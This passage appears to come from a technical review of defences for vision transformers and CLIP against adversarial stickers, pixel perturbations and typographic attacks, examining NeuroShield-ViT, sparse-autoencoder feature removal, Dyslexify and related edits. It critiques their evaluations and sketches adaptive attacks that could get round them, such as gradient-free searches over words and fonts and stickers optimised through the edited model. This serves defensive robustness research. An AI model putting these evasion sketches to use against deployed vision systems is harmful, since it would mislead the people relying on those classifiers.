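Clean accuracy shouldn't depend on how many stickers the attacker uses, because unaltered images carry none, yet it falls from 85.1% to 67.5%. Either the model changed between rows or the column measures something else. The 79.8% can't be read as the usual clean accuracy.

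The attack probably didn't take the filter into account. Khanal and colleagues optimised the stickers with LaVAN, a gradient attack from 2018, then placed them on the test images. They describe gradients of a classifier's scores but don't mention passing them through the filter. An adaptive attack could therefore lower the 46.3% considerably.

The filter also probably won't stop a sticker designed to evade it. A 1% sticker is about 22 pixels wide, and for more than half of its pixels, even the largest window contains only sticker. The filter can smooth the fine texture there but can't replace it with the surrounding image, so an attacker could use coarser patterns. This is consistent with the results, in which the filter's advantage shrinks from 15 points with four small stickers to 1.4 points with a single large one.

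Placing stickers in the corners of an image helps a defence that votes over vertical strips, because the stickers touch many of the same strips. The top and bottom stickers on each side line up vertically, and strips wrap around from one edge of the image to the other, so some touch stickers on both sides. Four stickers in the corners touch only 62 of the 19-pixel-wide strips, while four spread across the width can touch 160.

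Khanal and colleagues define robust accuracy using the certificate's required lead of more than $2\Delta$, but their filter can let a sticker affect more strips than $\Delta$ allows for. A 7-pixel window spreads a sticker's influence by three pixels on each side, which could be handled by assuming a sticker six pixels wider. The attention map is a bigger problem. If it comes from a network that sees the whole image, a sticker can change the filter's weights anywhere, so no strip is certain to be free of its influence. Leaving out the attention map lowered robust accuracy by 3.4 points in their tests, but would make a real certificate possible.

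## Switching off neurons, heads or features in a finished model

Adversarial training needs many attacked images, and certified voting needs many passes through the network. It takes less computation to find the parts of a finished ViT that an attack acts through and weaken them, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Researchers have tried this against pixel perturbations and against words written in the image. They report large gains in both cases, but the evidence is much stronger for written words.

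### How NeuroShield-ViT works

Islam and colleagues designed NeuroShield-ViT after finding that a perturbation has little visible effect in the early layers and a large one later. A neuron here is any single number that an attention or feed-forward layer outputs. The method has three steps:

1. Collect calibration pairs, each consisting of a clean photograph and an attacked version of it.
2. Select the neurons that are important only under attack, with the same ranking that Islam and colleagues used to trace the perturbation.
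3. At test time, multiply the activations of these neurons by a small constant, usually 0.1.

Step 2 requires the clean version of each attacked image, which a defender doesn't have for a new input. The defender must therefore choose the neurons in advance, and the edit affects clean images too.

For their main results, Islam and colleagues used 50 calibration pairs and trained no weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the edit. Imagenette has only ten classes. "Matching" is the attack they used on the representation in their layer-by-layer study.

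| Model and test set | Clean | One step | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 100 ImageNet classes | 88.0 → 85.7 | 68.0 → 72.3 | 20.2 → 70.3 | 11.7 → 71.3 | 0.0 → 71.6 |
| ViT-B, Imagenette | 85.2 → 84.5 | 53.6 → 60.0 | 23.4 → 62.2 | 15.6 → 72.3 | 0.0 → 77.8 |
| DeiT-B, 100 ImageNet classes | 79.0 → 72.7 | 68.0 → 68.0 | 24.1 → 44.2 | 10.0 → 52.3 | 2.4 → 64.3 |
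| ViT-S, 100 ImageNet classes | 81.5 → 71.0 | 54.2 → 53.2 | 11.3 → 40.7 | 1.0 → 33.0 | 0.0 → 24.0 |

The paper's headline figure of 77.8% is for the matching attack on Imagenette, not for PGD. ViT-S gained less than the larger models and lost 10.5 percentage points of clean accuracy on the ImageNet classes.

The edit also worked on classes that Islam and colleagues had not used to choose the neurons. With neurons chosen on Imagenette, ViT-B kept 60.0% accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes under 100 steps of PGD. Editing layer 0 alone was nearly as effective as editing every layer.

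### Signs that the attack missed the edited model

The tests used 200 images per dataset, so an accuracy of 71% has a standard error of about three points. Chance can't explain a gain of sixty points. (With 200 images, every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.5%, which 85.7% and 71.3% are not. They may be averages over several runs.)

More worryingly, extra attack steps did not reliably do more damage after the edit, which is one of the usual signs of a failed attack. Before the edit, 100 steps of PGD did far more damage to ViT-B than one step. After it, accuracy on the ImageNet classes was 72.3% under one step, 70.3% under 20 and 71.3% under 100. On Imagenette, the one-step attack did the most damage, and the 100-step attack did less than the 20-step one.

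The cause may be gradient masking, which Islam and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the small gain against the one-step attack. A simpler explanation is that they computed the attacked images on the original model and then showed them to the edited one. Their algorithm takes finished pairs of clean and attacked images, and they don't describe running any attack through the edited network. The result for the matching attack is especially hard to explain otherwise, because it succeeded on every test image against the original ViT-B but failed on most of them after a few neurons were turned down. The same doubt applies to the R-Adapt results.

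Transferred attacks would also explain why editing layer 0 is enough. PGD tunes a perturbation to one chain of computations, and a change in the first layer alters the input to every later layer. The choice of neurons may matter little, since accuracy still reached 68% at the best setting with only 5% of the calibration pairs, about ten photographs. Islam and colleagues report no control in which they turned down the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

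Islam and colleagues' comparison with adversarial training is too weak to show an advantage for their method. They trained the baseline for 20 epochs on the 200 pairs in their calibration set, and it reached 27.5% under PGD. The recipes that produce robust ViTs use all 1.28 million ImageNet images. The ImageNet results in this comparison are labelled as 100 steps of PGD but repeat the figures given elsewhere for 20 steps. The paper also gives no perturbation budget for PGD or the one-step attack, so readers can't compare the results with other defences.

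### A test that would settle the question

An adaptive attack on NeuroShield-ViT needs no special technique. If the edit turns down the same neurons at every token, a feed-forward layer becomes

$$\text{FF}(z) = \text{GELU}(zW_1 + b_1)\,D\,W_2 + b_2$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with 0.1 for the chosen neurons and 1 for the others. The product $DW_2$ is simply another weight matrix. The edited model is therefore an ordinary ViT with slightly different weights and no adversarial training, and ordinary ViTs keep almost no accuracy at 4/255. If the list of neurons differs between tokens, the edit is still multiplication by fixed numbers, and the attacker can differentiate through it exactly.

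The test would fix the list of neurons, state a perturbation budget and run PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts through the edited network, followed by AutoAttack. An image would count as correct only if the edited model classified it correctly under these attacks and under the perturbation made for the original model. Repeating the test with randomly chosen neurons would show whether it matters which neurons are switched off. If direct attacks reduced the edited model's accuracy to that of the original, the reported gain would only be protection against images made to attack the original model. If the edited model remained much more accurate at the same budget, the early neurons would be worth studying much more closely.

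No one appears to have published a replication or adaptive test of NeuroShield-ViT. Until someone does, the 71.3% is best read as accuracy on a particular set of attacked images.

### Removing the features of written words

Typographic attacks on CLIP are a better target for this kind of edit because the harmful signal is known to be written text. A researcher can print a word on thousands of photographs, compare the model's activations on these and on the originals, and look for the neurons, heads or features that respond to the writing.

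In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) switched off features of a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32. They selected features that were much more active on images with an added word, plus others with similar directions, for a total of 495 of the autoencoder's 49,152 features. Setting these to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

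They compared the result with Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method by Azuma and Matsui that leaves the image network unchanged and puts a learned token before the class name in each caption. The test sets were RTA-100, which has 1,000 real and synthetic attacks, PAINT (110 images) and Disentangling (171 images). The last two contain photographs of objects with words on sticky notes.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
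|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| 495 features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

On its own, Joseph and colleagues' method beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, where one percentage point is about one photograph, although they describe it as state of the art. Combining the two defences worked best on Disentangling, probably because they change different networks.

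Another of their experiments suggests that SAE features may be better targets than neurons. CLIP classified portraits as men or women, a task where blond hair is a misleading clue. Removing features for blond hair from one layer raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 77.8% to 81.1%. Removing neurons chosen in the same way raised it to at most 78.9%. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so switching one off also removes information needed for the task.

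### Removing the heads that read

*Dyslexify* removes whole attention heads. Its developers added words near the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score based on

$$T = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{text}} A_{\text{CLS},i}}{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} A_{\text{CLS},i}}$$

which is the share of the CLS token's attention to patches that falls on the writing. They then went down the ranking and removed each head whose removal improved accuracy on images with added words. The search stopped when clean accuracy would have fallen by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had not helped. A removed head no longer writes anything to the CLS token, but it still updates the patch tokens.

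The search removed at most 10.1% of the heads in any of five CLIP models. On Disentangling, accuracy rose by 31.1 points to 85.0% for ViT-B, but only by 10.0 points to 60.6% for ViT-L. Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 100 classes changed by less than 0.7 points. The largest loss on any clean dataset was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on photographs of aircraft. The developers also tested a CLIP-based model for skin lesions. Adding misleading words lowered its accuracy by up to 22%, and removing heads raised its accuracy under attack by up to 19.3%.

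A head can attend to writing without passing on what it says, because its output also depends on the value vectors. The July 2026 method takes these into account. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, draw random directions $u$ in the space of a head's output and compute, for every patch $j$,

$$\frac{\partial F(u)}{\partial s_j} = A_j\left(v_j \cdot u - F(u)\right), \qquad F(u) = \sum_m A_m\,(v_m \cdot u)$$

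where $s_j$ is the CLS token's attention score for the patch. The value is large if the patch already gets attention and contributes more to direction $u$ than the average token does. A head counts as a reading head if the positive values fall mostly on writing, and its score is at least one standard deviation above the average for its layer. The search covers only the last fifth of the blocks and takes under a minute per model. In the selected heads, the CLS token then attends only to itself.

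The next table averages accuracy over five CLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The clean accuracy without a defence comes from the group's follow-up paper of November 2026.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Clean ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify, rerun with little data | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 81.3% |
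| Dyslexify, as first reported | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Random directions (July 2026) | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 81.0% |

The July method did best on average, but for ViT-L it reached 68.3% on Disentangling, compared with 77.2% for Defense-Prefix. Small differences between the methods are also unreliable. Another rerun of Dyslexify, in the November paper, averaged only 63.7% on Disentangling.

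In that follow-up, Liu and colleagues selected heads by training a sparse dictionary for each one. They also ran the control that NeuroShield-ViT lacks, removing twenty random sets of late heads, each as large as the selected set. Averaged over these sets, accuracy under attack fell in three of the five models and rose by at most 7.9 points in the others, while clean accuracy fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Removing the selected heads raised accuracy under attack by 12.8 to 23.3 points. This beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest.

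Liu and colleagues also tried switching off a selected head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on images without writing. In the largest model, this reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 3.3 points to 0.4. It also gave less protection, and average accuracy on Disentangling fell from 82.4% to 76.8%.

### Editing one direction along a circuit

Removing a head also discards whatever else it does. Żukowska and colleagues instead remove one direction from the outputs that feed a circuit. For component $j$ and patch $p$, they average the difference between normalised activations with and without the word to get a direction $v_{j,p}$, and then compute

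$$h_p^{\text{new}} = h_p - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(c_p)\,v_{j,p}, \qquad c_p \approx \frac{h_p \cdot v_{j,p}}{\|v_{j,p}\|^2}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the part of the activation that points towards the written word. If the activation points away from the written word, the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

This stopped nearly all attacks with large words, but accuracy on the attacked images rose only from 34.7% to 50.0%, compared with 57.0% for the unedited model on clean images. Some images therefore no longer received the attacker's label but were still misclassified. For small words, the attack success rate fell from 39.4% to 1.6%. For text around the edge of the image, it fell from 39.5% to 3.1%, but with a larger loss of clean accuracy, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

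Żukowska and colleagues found these circuits using 13 words that worked well as attacks, and the reported averages appear to cover the same words. A defender usually won't know the attacker's word, so a test on new words would be more informative.

### What the edits leave in the image tokens

Dyslexify protects only the CLS token. Models such as LLaVA pass the patch tokens, which still contain the writing, to a language model. So in the July study, Liu, Ye and colleagues set the selected heads to zero for all tokens and tested several such models on multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading words. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 48.2% to 49.8% for Gemma3-12B, but hardly changed for InternVL3.5-8B. In the November follow-up, removing random heads from the same layers did about as well on the easy and medium questions. The small gains in these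 larger models are therefore weak evidence that the method found the right heads.

Someone who uses a closed model can't edit its heads, so *QuISE* (2026) works on the input. It finds the writing in the image that influences the answer, replaces it with irrelevant text in two different ways, and changes the model's answer only if the two edited images lead to a valid consensus. The model can also still read, whereas switching off reading heads is likely to harm tasks such as reading road signs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but have not measured it.

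### Whether an attacker can work around the edit

A written word fools CLIP because part of the network recognises the letters. An attacker can change the word or the font, but the model must still recognise the result as writing. Liu and colleagues found almost the same heads in ViT-B/16 with scrambled letters as with real words, with a rank correlation of 0.98. These heads apparently respond more to the form of writing than to its meaning, so switching them off should also protect against words the defender never tested.

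A pixel perturbation has no fixed content of this kind. PGD uses whatever directions raise the loss in the model under attack, and NeuroShield-ViT turns down only the neurons that one set of perturbations used. Suppose the correct class leads by 8 points on a photograph. If many small changes add up as Goodfellow and colleagues describe, a perturbation of 4/255 can erase that lead when the average gradient is 0.0034 per pixel value. An edit would have to keep the gradient below that size in every direction the attacker might use, and turning down the neurons that an old perturbation used doesn't do this.

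None of these studies reports an attack optimised against its edited model. An attacker could search for one without gradients, as Square Attack does, by trying different words, fonts, sizes and positions. The Dyslexify paper calls such a test infeasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable, which is too pessimistic. The paper also warns that someone could craft inputs to make the reading heads attend more to the image. Liu and colleagues list extreme warping, handwriting, very low contrast and attacks through heads they did not select as plausible ways round their defence, but test none of them.

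There is reason to expect that a search would find words that still fool the edited model. In one of their examples, a head in ViT-B/16 picked up the word "cauliflower" but missed "pot", while another head did the reverse. After the July edit, ViT-B/16 still chose the written word on 12.6% of RTA-100 images. If every new word had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten words on a photograph would succeed 74% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because on some photographs nearly every word will fail. Trying a few hundred words on each image would measure the true figure without using gradients. A second test could optimise the pixels of a sticker directly through the edited model. The sticker would not need to contain a word, so it might avoid the reading heads altogether.
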